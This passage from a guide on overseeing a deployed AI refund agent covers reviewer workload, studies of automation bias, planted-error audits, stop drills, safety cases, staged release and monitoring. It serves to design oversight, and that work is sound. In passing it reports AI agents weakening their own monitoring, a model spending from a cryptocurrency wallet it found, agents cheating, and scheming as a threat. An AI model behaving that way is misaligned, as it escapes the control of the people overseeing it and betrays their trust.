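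| Approval of selected actions | Enough for the selected cases, with somebody always on hand | The same, plus a reliable way to select cases | To refuse or change the action, and to widen the selection |
| Live monitoring | Constant attention while the agent runs | A current view that a person can follow | To stop the agent without asking a manager |
| Audit afterwards | Scheduled hours, with no rush | Complete logs and the original emails | To correct records, recover money and restrict the agent |

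*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sorts oversight more coarsely. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors the agent and steps in on exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall results. These labels do not show whether the person can do the job. A clerk in the loop who sees only "Approve refund of $90?" would not know if the customer had already received $90 for the same order.

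In one of IMDA's cases, Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, needs user approval for only some actions. It can read files without approval. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a command is permanent for that command or project, so one approval can cover many later actions that nobody reviews. Tencent partly compensates for this by requiring new approval when a permitted command looks suspicious. It also explains complex commands in plain language. IMDA doesn't report how many harmful commands users catch.

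### The review load

Suppose a clerk needs 90 seconds to check one of the refund agent's cases properly. Checking all 2,000 daily cases would take 50 hours, the work of more than six full-time clerks. Checking only the riskiest 5%, or 100 cases, would take 2.5 hours.

Reviewers would still miss errors even if they checked every case. If 1% of cases are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, they stop 12 of the 20 errors each day and miss 8. Both rates are assumptions that the retailer should replace with its own measurements.

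How well selective review works depends on how many of the errors are in the selected cases. If the riskiest 5% contains half of the 20 errors, and clerks with more time per shift catch 80% of those, they stop 8 and miss 12. That is 4 more misses than with full review, but catching each error takes about 19 minutes of work instead of more than 4 hours. Few retailers would pay a clerk for 4 hours to prevent a $50 mistake. It makes sense to select cases by how much harm an error could do as well as by how likely an error is.

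Two agents with nearly the same accuracy can need quite different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. For the refund agent, that difference would mean reviewing 192 more cases a day, which would take 4.8 hours. A plausible reason for such a difference is that one system's errors are easier to pick out in advance.

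Sending more actions to a tired reviewer can let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer overseeing 125 coding-agent actions. The reviewer was fully reliable up to a set number of reviews, then lost 2 percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. With that capacity set at 50 reviews, a reviewer who saw every action let 39% of the dangerous ones through. When the system sent only the riskiest 72% of actions to the reviewer and allowed the rest automatically, 22% of the dangerous ones got through.

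Under the same assumptions, one clerk who checked all 100 of the riskiest refund cases in a row would be about 76% reliable on average, while two clerks with 50 cases each would not tire at all. These figures only illustrate the effect, because Turan chose the fatigue curve and did not measure it on people. The retailer can check for fatigue by comparing how many errors clerks catch early and late in a shift.

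### How many errors people catch

Reviewers may miss errors because of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. This bias can lead people to overlook a problem that the system has not flagged, or to follow the system's advice when it is wrong.

In the experiment closest to the clerks' task, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions proposed by an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Some of these violations were visible only to someone who knew what the agent had done earlier. Four groups saw different amounts of information:

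| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log of every step as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

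Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Rearranging the facts may have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows is small enough to be due to chance. For the refund agent, the prompt could show that a $90 payment would bring total refunds on a $100 order to $180. A clerk could judge this total much faster than a list of past payments.

The assumed catch rate of 60% is within the range of these results, but real clerks could do worse. Half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, whereas a clerk checking every refund would see one unsafe request in a hundred and have less reason to stay alert. Better information also made the volunteers slightly more likely to refuse safe requests. If clerks refused 14% of correct actions, as the last group did, about 280 customers a day would have to wait unnecessarily.

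People checking finished work also miss many errors, and they are often confident when they do. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote short Python programs with a coding agent. Some of the agent's programs contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects, and in 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they failed, although some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the code.

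Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round of tasks and 51% in the second. They saw their results between rounds, so feedback, practice or both may explain the improvement. Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with agents made no difference. The retailer should therefore choose reviewers who know its refund rules well, even if they have never used an agent.

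A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a hidden defect came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a clerk may not stay careful for long after a bad refund.

A clearer display of an agent's work can make people more confident in their judgements without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that works through a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In one study, participants recognised between 39% and 65% of wrong answers, depending on how the display summarised the agent's work. The tasks also differed between displays, so this is weak evidence about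 which display is best. In the last study, a new interface helped people find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on overall accuracy. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. Across the studies, participants often said they had accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps looked reasonable.

People monitoring an agent live can miss what it does. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched agents use websites designed to manipulate visitors. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and often missing actions because the page changed too fast. They also reported noticing fewer manipulative designs than when they used the sites themselves. They still avoided some of the manipulation because they often stopped a task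 when the agent did something unexpected. The refund agent handles about four emails a minute, so a clerk watching it would do better with a short list of unusual payments than with a live view of every step.

### Experts and wrong advice

Doctors using AI advisers are a relevant case because they have expert knowledge and good reasons to be careful. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians on skin-disease questions. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so the advice helped on average.

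But when a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer in only 65% of cases. The rate was 35% (8 of 23) when the physician thought a cited source supported the AI's answer and 92% (23 of 25) when none seemed to. Physicians judged the sources themselves, so those already persuaded by the answer may have read them more generously. A refund request that quotes a line of company policy could have a similar effect on a clerk.

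One common remedy is to have reviewers form their own judgement before they see the system's. The physicians did this, and many still gave up correct answers. The method does leave a record, so an auditor can see each time a reviewer changed a right answer to a wrong one.

Training doesn't remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases. Those who received correct advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% for the quality of their diagnosis. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. The gap was probably larger on those three cases, because both groups received correct advice on the other three.

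*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment that found a much stronger effect. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system, which was right on the first ten and wrong on 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The refund agent will also be right many times in a row before a clerk sees its first serious mistake.

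*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found evidence of automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts do tasks from their own field, while several of the nine paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake. Clerks who know the refund rules may therefore do better than volunteers. The physicians in the recent studies were also experts, but they worked on test cases, so no real patient could be harmed.

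Data from real work is scarcer and harder to interpret. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three laboratory experiments run by a person and a team of agents. The person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of the agents. These shares can't be compared with the detection rates above, because other agents found many of the errors first. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person noticed when results made no physical sense. The retailer might benefit in a similar way if software checked amounts and order numbers and clerks judged whether a customer's story was plausible.

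How a company sets up the review also affects the result. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures if they had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, and people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. If a clerk can approve a refund with one click but has to write a paragraph to refuse it, the retailer is encouraging approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring reviewers to give a reason whether they agree or disagree, which makes the effort more equal.

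### Auditing the reviewers

Oversight can stop working when agents produce more work than people can examine and reviewers start approving it automatically. Reid and colleagues call this "oversight saturation," and nothing looks wrong until a serious error gets through. To find out whether this has happened, a company has to test its reviewers as well as its agent.

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of proposed actions that people reject or change. IMDA warns that a low rate may signal rubber-stamping, but a good agent also produces a low rate. Suppose a clerk checks 1,000 proposed refunds and refuses 6, all of them correctly. Two very different situations could produce that result:

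| | Good agent, attentive clerk | Poor agent, inattentive clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds proposed | 10 | 60 |
| Share the clerk catches | 60% | 10% |
| Refunds refused | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong refunds paid | 4 | 54 |

An auditor can tell these situations apart by planting 20 wrong refund requests in the clerk's queue at unannounced times. The attentive clerk should catch about 12 of them and the inattentive one about 2. Dividing the override rate by the share caught gives an estimate of the agent's own error rate, which is 0.6% ÷ 0.6 = 1% with the attentive clerk and 0.6% ÷ 0.1 = 6% with the inattentive one.

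If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the test will overstate the clerk's catch rate and understate the agent's error rate. Duplicate refunds and payments on the wrong order are good choices because the agent might make those mistakes. Twenty errors are also too few for a precise result. If a clerk catches 12 of 20, the clerk's true catch rate could be from about 36% to 81%, while catching 60 of 100 narrows the range to about 50% to 70%. The payment system must recognise every planted request and refuse to pay it, in case the clerk approves it.

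Response times can also help show whether people are really checking the agent's work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviews that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. A clerk who approves a difficult $200 claim in four seconds has probably not read it. A long review is weaker evidence that the clerk read the claim, since the clerk may have stepped away.

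Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that people may adapt to whatever the company measures. A clerk whose manager wants a higher override rate can raise it by refusing more valid refunds. The retailer should tell clerks that it plants errors, and respond to poor results with breaks, rotation or training before it considers discipline. A second person can also recheck a random sample of approved refunds, which reveals real errors and doesn't require planting any.

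Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, so that they keep the skills to judge it. The retailer could have each clerk handle some refund emails from start to finish every week. Their position paper draws on earlier research and does not test whether the whole set of measures works.

### Stopping the agent and undoing its work

There seems to be much less research on stopping agents than on approving their actions, so the retailer will have to learn mostly from its own drills. In a stop drill, a manager raises a false alarm and times how long the staff on duty take to stop the agent. The manager should keep timing until the last payment goes out, because payments may continue after someone presses the stop button. If the stop takes 12 minutes, the agent can handle another 50 emails and pay out up to $10,000 at the $200 limit.

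The first drill should use the test copy of the system. A later drill on the live system, at a quiet hour, would show whether the clerk on duty can find the stop button and feels free to press it.

If the agent spends about a minute on each email, it will be partway through about four when somebody stops it. Suppose it has refunded the customer for the broken kettle but has not yet updated the order record. When staff restart it, the record will still show no refund, so the agent may issue a second one unless the payment system blocks it. If the agent has updated the record but not replied, the customer hears nothing and writes again.

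The retailer therefore needs two ways to stop the agent. A pause would let it finish its current cases but stop it from taking new ones, which suits a minor fault. An emergency stop would cut off its access to payments immediately and give a clerk a list of the unfinished cases. The retailer should test both in a drill, then restart the agent and check that no customer receives the same payment twice.

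Some agents also start subagents, other agents that do parts of a task, and stopping the main agent does not necessarily stop them. The refund agent has none, but the same problem would arise if it sent claims to a courier's agent, which the retailer cannot switch off. The retailer would need a way to withdraw a claim and somebody at the courier to call. After any drill, staff should check whether anything the agent started is still running.

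An agent's credentials, meaning its passwords and keys, remain valid until someone cancels them. The refund agent has its own key to the payment system, which the retailer can cancel without affecting anything else. But the agent shares its database login with the company's website, so cancelling that login would take the website down. The retailer should give the agent its own database login before deployment, then try all the agent's credentials after a drill to confirm that none works.

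The ability to undo the agent's work needs a separate test. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that restoring a system can leave outside consequences in place, and recommends measuring these effects and their cost. If the retailer restored last night's copy of the order database, the false entries would disappear, but so would every genuine order since then. The money would still be gone, and the customers would still have the emails. The retailer could measure recovery by recording how much money comes back from the next 20 mistaken refunds that clerks discover, and how long that takes.

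The drills should also test what happens when no supervisor is available. IMDA recommends that systems deny an action by default when the person who should approve it is unreachable. To test this, a clerk leaves a request for a $150 refund unanswered and checks that the agent keeps waiting. Somebody also needs to see the growing queue of unanswered requests, or customers will wait days for money they are owed.

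### Approval or readiness to intervene

People who work on oversight disagree about whether a person should approve every consequential action or let the agent work and be ready to step in.

Mitchell and colleagues support explicit checks before an agent takes a consequential step. The best argument for these checks is that an interruption comes too late if the agent has already sent the money. Live monitoring also depends on somebody noticing the problem in time, and the people who watched agents on manipulative websites often missed what happened. Approval is imperfect, but Hossain and colleagues' volunteers stopped about three quarters of the unsafe requests when they had good information.

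Those who favour readiness to intervene can argue that people stop checking when agents ask for approval too often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt did not show what the action would do. The paper concludes that frequent, uninformative prompts push people to allow everything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approved fewer individual actions but interrupted more often, which also fits this view.

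This evidence shows that requiring constant approval works badly, but it doesn't show that people catch more errors by watching the agent instead. None of these studies had the same people supervise the same task both ways and compared how much harm they failed to prevent.

Technical limits can reduce how often an agent needs to ask for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that its coding agent showed users 84% fewer permission prompts when it could act freely inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can affect. This works only if the sandbox is set up correctly. Some other products ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. That would help little with the refund agent, because most of its plans contain only one payment.

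Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, takes a middle position. An agent may act alone when a mistake would have minor consequences and be easy to reverse, but a person must approve actions with serious, irreversible consequences. An agent that removes fraudulent emails could read every mailbox without approval but would need it to delete a message permanently. Dayos applies a similar idea when it sorts its IT tickets into tiers.

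Approval rules for the refund agent have to take account of cost as well as reversibility. Every reply to a customer is irreversible, so requiring approval for all irreversible actions would bring back the 50 hours of daily review. The retailer could instead keep clerks' approval for refunds above $100 and second refunds on an order, and have the payment system suspend all other refunds once they reached a daily total, which would limit the loss even if nobody was watching.

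## Deciding on deployment and reassessing in operation

After the tests and drills, someone at the retailer has to decide whether the refund agent can go live. Some controls may have worked better than others. For instance, the payment system may block every duplicate refund while clerks miss four in ten of the other errors. A safety case, or structured argument that the system is safe enough, helps that person judge whether the strong controls make up for the weak ones.

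### A safety case for the refund agent

The nuclear, defence and car industries have used safety cases for decades, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is facts that people can trust, such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

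"The refund agent is safe" is too vague to test. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the main claim identify the model version, the tools, the operating conditions, the agent's authority and the acceptable level of risk. With invented results, a short case for the refund agent might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | For 90 days after full release, wrong payments will average no more than $700 a day, and refunds without a clerk's approval will never exceed $30,000 in a day |
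| Conditions | The tested model version, instructions and tools; customers in the home market; a clerk approves refunds above $100 and second refunds on an order |
| Argument 1 | The payment system enforces the limits in its own code, so no email can change them |
| Evidence | Testers tried to exceed every limit, including with simultaneous requests, and the system refused each time |
| Argument 2 | The remaining errors are rare and small |
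| Evidence | 12 wrong payments in a test on 3,000 past emails, averaging $50 each |
| Argument 3 | Staff can stop the agent before losses build up |
| Evidence | A stop drill took four minutes |
| Known gaps | No test on December emails; tests for prompt injection cover only known attacks |
| Residual risk accepted by | The head of customer service |

The $700 figure comes from the test, where there were 12 wrong payments in 3,000 emails. That is a rate of 0.4%, or eight wrong payments a day at 2,000 emails a day. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as about 0.65%, or 13 wrong payments a day, which would cost $650. If clerks took three minutes per email and earned $25 an hour, handling all the emails would cost $2,500 a day, so a manager could reasonably accept losses of this size.

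The person who accepts the residual risk should have the authority to refuse the release, and any losses should come out of that person's budget. A project leader with a launch date to meet is a poor choice. Even a suitable manager can accept losses only on the retailer's behalf. If the agent sends a customer's address to a stranger, the customer bears the harm, so the retailer needs a separate and stricter claim about personal details.

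*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also warns against combining pieces of evidence without checking whether they share a weakness. Suppose the people who marked the 3,000 test results and the clerks who approve large refunds all rely on the order record. If a courier's scan has wrongly marked a parcel as returned, both groups will miss the error, so the case is weaker than the separate pieces of evidence suggest.

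### How far a published safety case got

Published safety cases for advanced AI are still at an early stage. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) draws on existing cases about deceptive AI and describes them as theoretical "sketches".

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a detailed example involving a coding agent at RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues built this case as part of a 12-week trial. In it, the chief executive wants an agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 model to write robot software. The main claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000.

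The team first tried to reuse a Google DeepMind safety case, which argued that the model lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly working against its users. The team raised objections it could not answer. For example, the argument assumed that an AI system needs human-like stealth to cause harm, but an agent could do damage by acting faster than its overseers can respond.

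The team then based its argument mainly on controls, such as monitoring the agent's code and making the robots robust to faulty software. But it had no evidence yet that the new controls would work. Of the 18 objections it listed, 17 remained unresolved. The team planned to drop the argument about the model's abilities, which would remove 11 of these and leave six. One of those six was that nobody had explained where the figure of 1 in 10,000 came from.

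The team ended up deciding whether to pay for more controls and evidence, rather than whether to deploy the agent. The case never justified a deployment, even a fictional one, but it was still useful because it exposed the weak argument before anyone relied on it.

The refund agent's safety case is much easier to complete because its losses are mostly small payments and the retailer has thousands of past emails for testing. But the retailer will probably get little help from its model supplier. Barrett and colleagues found that developers of the most advanced models do not provide safety cases that customers could build on.

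### Refuse, simplify, narrow or release in stages

The retailer should refuse to deploy the agent if a single fault could cause a loss it cannot bear and nothing outside the model limits that loss. For example, if the payment system could not enforce a daily cap, a fault could still lead to payouts of $400,000 in a day. The retailer should also refuse if nobody with enough authority will accept the residual risk.

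A fixed workflow may handle most of a task with less risk than an agent. *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* describes Dora, a British system that phones patients after cataract surgery. A rule-based program asks about a set list of symptoms, a fixed algorithm recommends a pass or fail, and a clinician reviews the result. In a planned multilingual trial, a language model will hold the conversation, but the fixed algorithm will still sort the patients.

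The retailer could divide the work in a similar way. A model would read each email and fill in a form with the order number, the item and the complaint, and an ordinary program would apply the refund policy. A dishonest email could still put false information in the form, but it could not make the program change another customer's address. But clerks would have to handle unusual emails. If 30% did not fit the form, that would be 600 emails a day, or 30 hours of work at three minutes each.

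If the retailer needs more flexibility than that, it can keep the agent but narrow its permissions, for example by letting it write only to the refund field. It should then repeat any test the change could affect, because an agent that can no longer write a note on an order might put the same information in its reply to the customer.

A staged release limits the damage from problems the tests missed. IMDA suggests limiting the first stage by user, by tool or by system. GovTech Singapore did all three when it introduced coding agents in October 2025. Only its own employees could use the agents, which could not connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol and worked only on lower-risk systems. During this stage, GovTech built central logging and tested further controls before it began extending access to developers in other agencies. It also learned that approval requests were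 tiring users, so it let the agents run some commands in a sandbox without asking.

### Criteria for widening and withdrawing autonomy

Utah has published numerical criteria for giving an AI system more autonomy. The state grants some companies temporary relief from its rules so they can test AI products under supervision. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation* sets out the conditions for Legion, a company whose system renews prescriptions. Physicians review the first 250 requests before they reach a pharmacy, and the required rate of agreement with the system is above 98%. They review the next 1,000 after they reach the pharmacy, with a required rate above 99%. After that, physicians check random samples every month.

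Two stages make the criteria much stronger. If physicians would disagree with 3% of a system's decisions in the long run, the system would have about a 13% chance of passing the first stage by luck, but almost no chance of passing the second.

The definition of agreement also matters, as another Utah pilot shows. Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions for 191 common drugs under a 12-month agreement, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026). After seven months, a doctor still had to review every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended. The company also reports 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either the first physician or a second one approved it. Since the second physician saw only cases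 the first had not approved, this method could only raise the figure.

Neither figure would meet Legion's first threshold, though Doctronic's agreement may set different thresholds. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has started an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, although outside testers had found possible weaknesses under deliberate attack.

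For the refund agent, the retailer could set these stages:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for moving up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Handle 100 emails a day, with a clerk approving every refund | At most 8 wrong refunds proposed in 1,000 checked cases |
| 2 | Handle 500 emails a day and refund up to $25 alone | At most 18 wrong payments in 3,000 audited cases, and a successful stop drill |
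| 3 | Handle all 2,000 emails and refund up to $100 alone | None; the permission expires after 90 days unless the manager renews it |

At 100 checks a day, the first two stages would take 40 days. An agent with a true error rate of 0.4% would have about a 98% chance of passing the first stage and a 96% chance of passing the second. An agent with a rate of 1% would pass the first stage about a third of the time, but the second only about 1% of the time. The auditors should choose cases at random, because checking only the risky ones would overstate the agent's error rate.

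Withdrawing autonomy should be faster than granting it. The retailer could move the agent back a stage whenever a day's audit of 100 cases finds three or more wrong payments. At an error rate of 0.4%, that would happen by chance only about once every four months. If the rate rose to 3%, the audit would have an 82% chance of triggering the rule within two days. Some events should stop the agent at once, such as a payment above a fixed limit or a leak of customers' details. The clerk on duty should be able to withdraw autonomy without asking anyone, but only the manager should be able to restore it.

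Staff also need to know what the agent has left unfinished. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* recommends keeping a record of outstanding obligations and who is responsible for them, and preserving it through updates and handovers. If the retailer suspends the refund agent, someone still has to pay the customers the agent has already promised refunds to.

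### Approving an agent whose activities nobody can list

These criteria work because the refund agent does one kind of job. A general-purpose agent such as a "digital worker" might compare suppliers one day and rewrite a contract the next, so nobody can list its activities before approval. For such an agent, Reid and colleagues suggest approving individual plans or building up evidence, as with an apprentice.

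Approving plans solves part of the problem because the reviewer sees a specific task instead of everything the agent might do. The reviewer can also see how the steps fit together, and might notice two $90 refunds on the same order. But agents choose later steps based on the results of earlier ones, so the plan may soon be out of date. For example, OpenAI's model found a cryptocurrency wallet and used it to pay for something, and a plan approved at the start would probably not have mentioned the wallet.

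The scaffolding would therefore have to block any action outside the approved plan and ask for a new approval. If a digital worker handled 40 tasks a day and each plan took three minutes to review, the reviewer would need two hours a day, and more if plans changed mid-task. Reviewers might also start approving plans out of habit, as they do with single actions.

Building up evidence takes less effort per task, and the evidence comes from real work, but it is hard to decide which tasks the evidence covers. Suppose the agent completes 1,000 tasks without a serious error, 50 of each of 20 types. The 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.3% for the same mix of tasks, but at about 6% for any one type. For a new type, there is no direct evidence.

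Managers will find it harder to judge which new tasks an AI agent is ready for than to judge this for an apprentice. People who can do a difficult job can generally do its easier parts, but this is less reliable for agents, whose abilities Reid and colleagues describe as "jagged", or strong in some areas and weak in others. A software update can also replace an agent's model overnight. A named manager must be answerable for the agent's actions, because the agent cannot be.

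The two suggestions work best together. The company could rely on accumulated evidence for tasks the agent has done many times, and require approval for any plan that involves a new type of task or an irreversible step. Even if nobody can list everything the agent might do, the company can list the accounts the agent can use and cap its spending from each. Without such limits, neither method offers much protection against a rare but very large loss.

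### What to monitor

Once the refund agent is live, the retailer needs several measures because each one misses something:

| Measure | What to record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Action logs | Every tool call, with the time, model version, order, amount and result | Problems that nobody looks for |
| Denied actions | Payments and database changes that the controls refused | Harmful actions that the agent has permission to take |
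| Reversals | Refunds and record changes that staff had to undo | Errors that nobody has found |
| Cost | Total refunds, model fees and clerks' time per case | Small losses within normal spending |
| Complaints | Complaints per 1,000 emails, sorted by cause | Overpayments, since few customers complain about them |
| Near misses | Wrong actions that a person or control stopped in time, or that happened to do no harm | Lucky escapes that left no trace |
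| Sampled audits | 100 random cases a day, checked against the original email and the payment record | Rare failures |

A fall in one of these numbers can be as worrying as a rise. If the payment system normally refuses ten duplicate refunds a day and the number drops to zero, the agent may have improved, or the rule that blocks duplicates may have stopped working. Staff can test the rule by sending the system a planted duplicate, which it must refuse.

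IMDA advises companies to decide in advance what should trigger an alert and what staff should do about it. For the refund agent, an unusual number of repeated tool calls could pause the case, while a slow rise in complaints could wait for a weekly review. IMDA also recommends keeping logs that nobody can delete. The refund agent should have no access to its own logs, especially since OpenAI has reported agents weakening their own monitoring.

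Reid and colleagues suggest recording both the information an agent received and how the agent interpreted it. If the courier reports a parcel as "received" and the agent's log shows that it treated the goods as returned, an investigator can see where the mistake began. The agent's explanation may not match how the model reached its decision, so the investigator should check the explanation against the tool calls.

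### What sampled audits can detect

Auditing 5% of the agent's cases means checking 100 a day, so it takes 300 days to check 30,000. If the auditors find no failures, the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 1 in 10,000. By then the agent will have handled 600,000 emails, and at that rate it would have failed on 60 of them.

An audit of this size is also slow to find rare failures. If one case in 10,000 goes wrong, the agent makes the mistake about once every five days, but the audit finds an example only about once every 100 days, typically after about 20 have occurred. That delay may be acceptable for a $50 overpayment, but not if each failure reveals a customer's address to a stranger.

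The model may well change during those 300 days. If the retailer switches models on day 290, the auditors will have checked only 1,000 of the new model's cases by day 300. If they find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, or six bad cases a day. Pooling all 30,000 cases would make the evidence look 30 times stronger than it is. If the model changes every 90 days, the auditors will never check more than 9,000 cases from any one version.

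*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) proposes a rule that evidence about one deployment never counts towards another. This is a sensible default for the model's decisions, but applying it to every part of the refund agent would waste useful evidence. If the payment system's code has not changed, earlier tests of its refund limits are still valid whichever model sends the requests.

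The retailer can rely less on random audits for failures that leave a clear pattern in the records, because a program can check all 2,000 cases every day. For example, it could find overpayments by comparing the total refunded on each order with the price paid.

When a new model arrives, the retailer can also run it alongside the old one on the same emails in the test copy. If the two models make different decisions on 3% of emails, staff have 60 cases a day to compare, which takes an hour and a half at 90 seconds each. The comparison would quickly show what has changed but would not reveal mistakes that both models make.

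### When to reassess

A safety case applies only under its stated conditions, so a change to any of them should prompt a new assessment. The retailer does not need to repeat every step each time:

| Trigger | Example | What to repeat first |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The supplier replaces the current version | All agent tests, then the staged release |
| New tool | The agent can book courier collections | The inventory and the hazard analysis |
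| New permission | The refund limit rises to $500 | The risk score, spending caps and approval rules |
| New data source | The agent starts reading product reviews | The search for paths that untrusted text can follow |
| New user group | The retailer opens in another country | Tests on that group's emails, including fairness tests |
| Incident | The agent refunds the wrong customer | The part of the safety case that should have prevented it |

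IMDA adds performance problems, changes in the business and new legal requirements to the list of triggers. It suggests a lighter review for small changes, such as refining a prompt, and a full review for a new model or more autonomy. This saves time, but Vaid's experiments with cheating agents suggest that a short prompt edit can have a large effect. A safer rule is to run a standard set of test emails after every edit and do a full review if the results change.

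A supplier may also change a model without telling its customers, as Lee and colleagues warn. The retailer should ask for a fixed model version and advance notice of changes in its contract. It can also run the same 50 test emails every morning and investigate any unexpected change in the results.

An agent can become unsuitable even if nobody changes it. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* makes this point about patients whose condition changes while the technology stays the same. The refund agent could likewise become unsuitable if fraudsters learn which stories it accepts, or if the clerk who knows the refund rules best leaves.

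An expiry date makes somebody look for such changes. Zeltser includes one in a table for recording decisions about agents, alongside the accountable person, the remaining risk and the events that reopen the decision. For the refund agent, the manager would have to renew the permission after 90 days, or the agent would go back to asking for approval.

### Reporting incidents

When something goes wrong, staff should first stop the affected actions and save the logs. Their report should record what happened, when it started, which model version was running, how much money or data was involved and how somebody noticed. They should also search for other cases with the same cause, because a fault that overpaid one customer has probably overpaid others.

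The retailer should tell the accountable manager about any serious incident the same day. It should tell affected customers what happened and whether they need to do anything. It should also tell the payment company, which may be able to stop a transfer if it hears quickly enough, and the model's supplier, which may know of similar cases. If the agent has entered another organisation's system, the retailer should tell that organisation immediately, not after twelve weeks as in the Medicare case. The retailer may also have to report a leak of personal details to the data-protection regulator, so it should find out the legal deadline before launch.

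Some people need to know about an agent before anything goes wrong. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the state's agreement with Doctronic only after the fact and called for the programme's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. State officials and the board then set up a joint working group, which they could have done before the launch. At the retailer, the payment team, the warehouse and the clerks should know the launch date and whom to call.

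Near misses should go into the same record as incidents. Reid and colleagues note that public databases mostly contain failures that made the news, while companies keep the less dramatic ones to themselves. The retailer will therefore learn most about its agent's everyday mistakes from its own records. Legion must send Utah a monthly report covering complaints, harm to patients, and how often physicians agreed with its system. The retailer's manager could ask for a similar report even though no regulator requires it.

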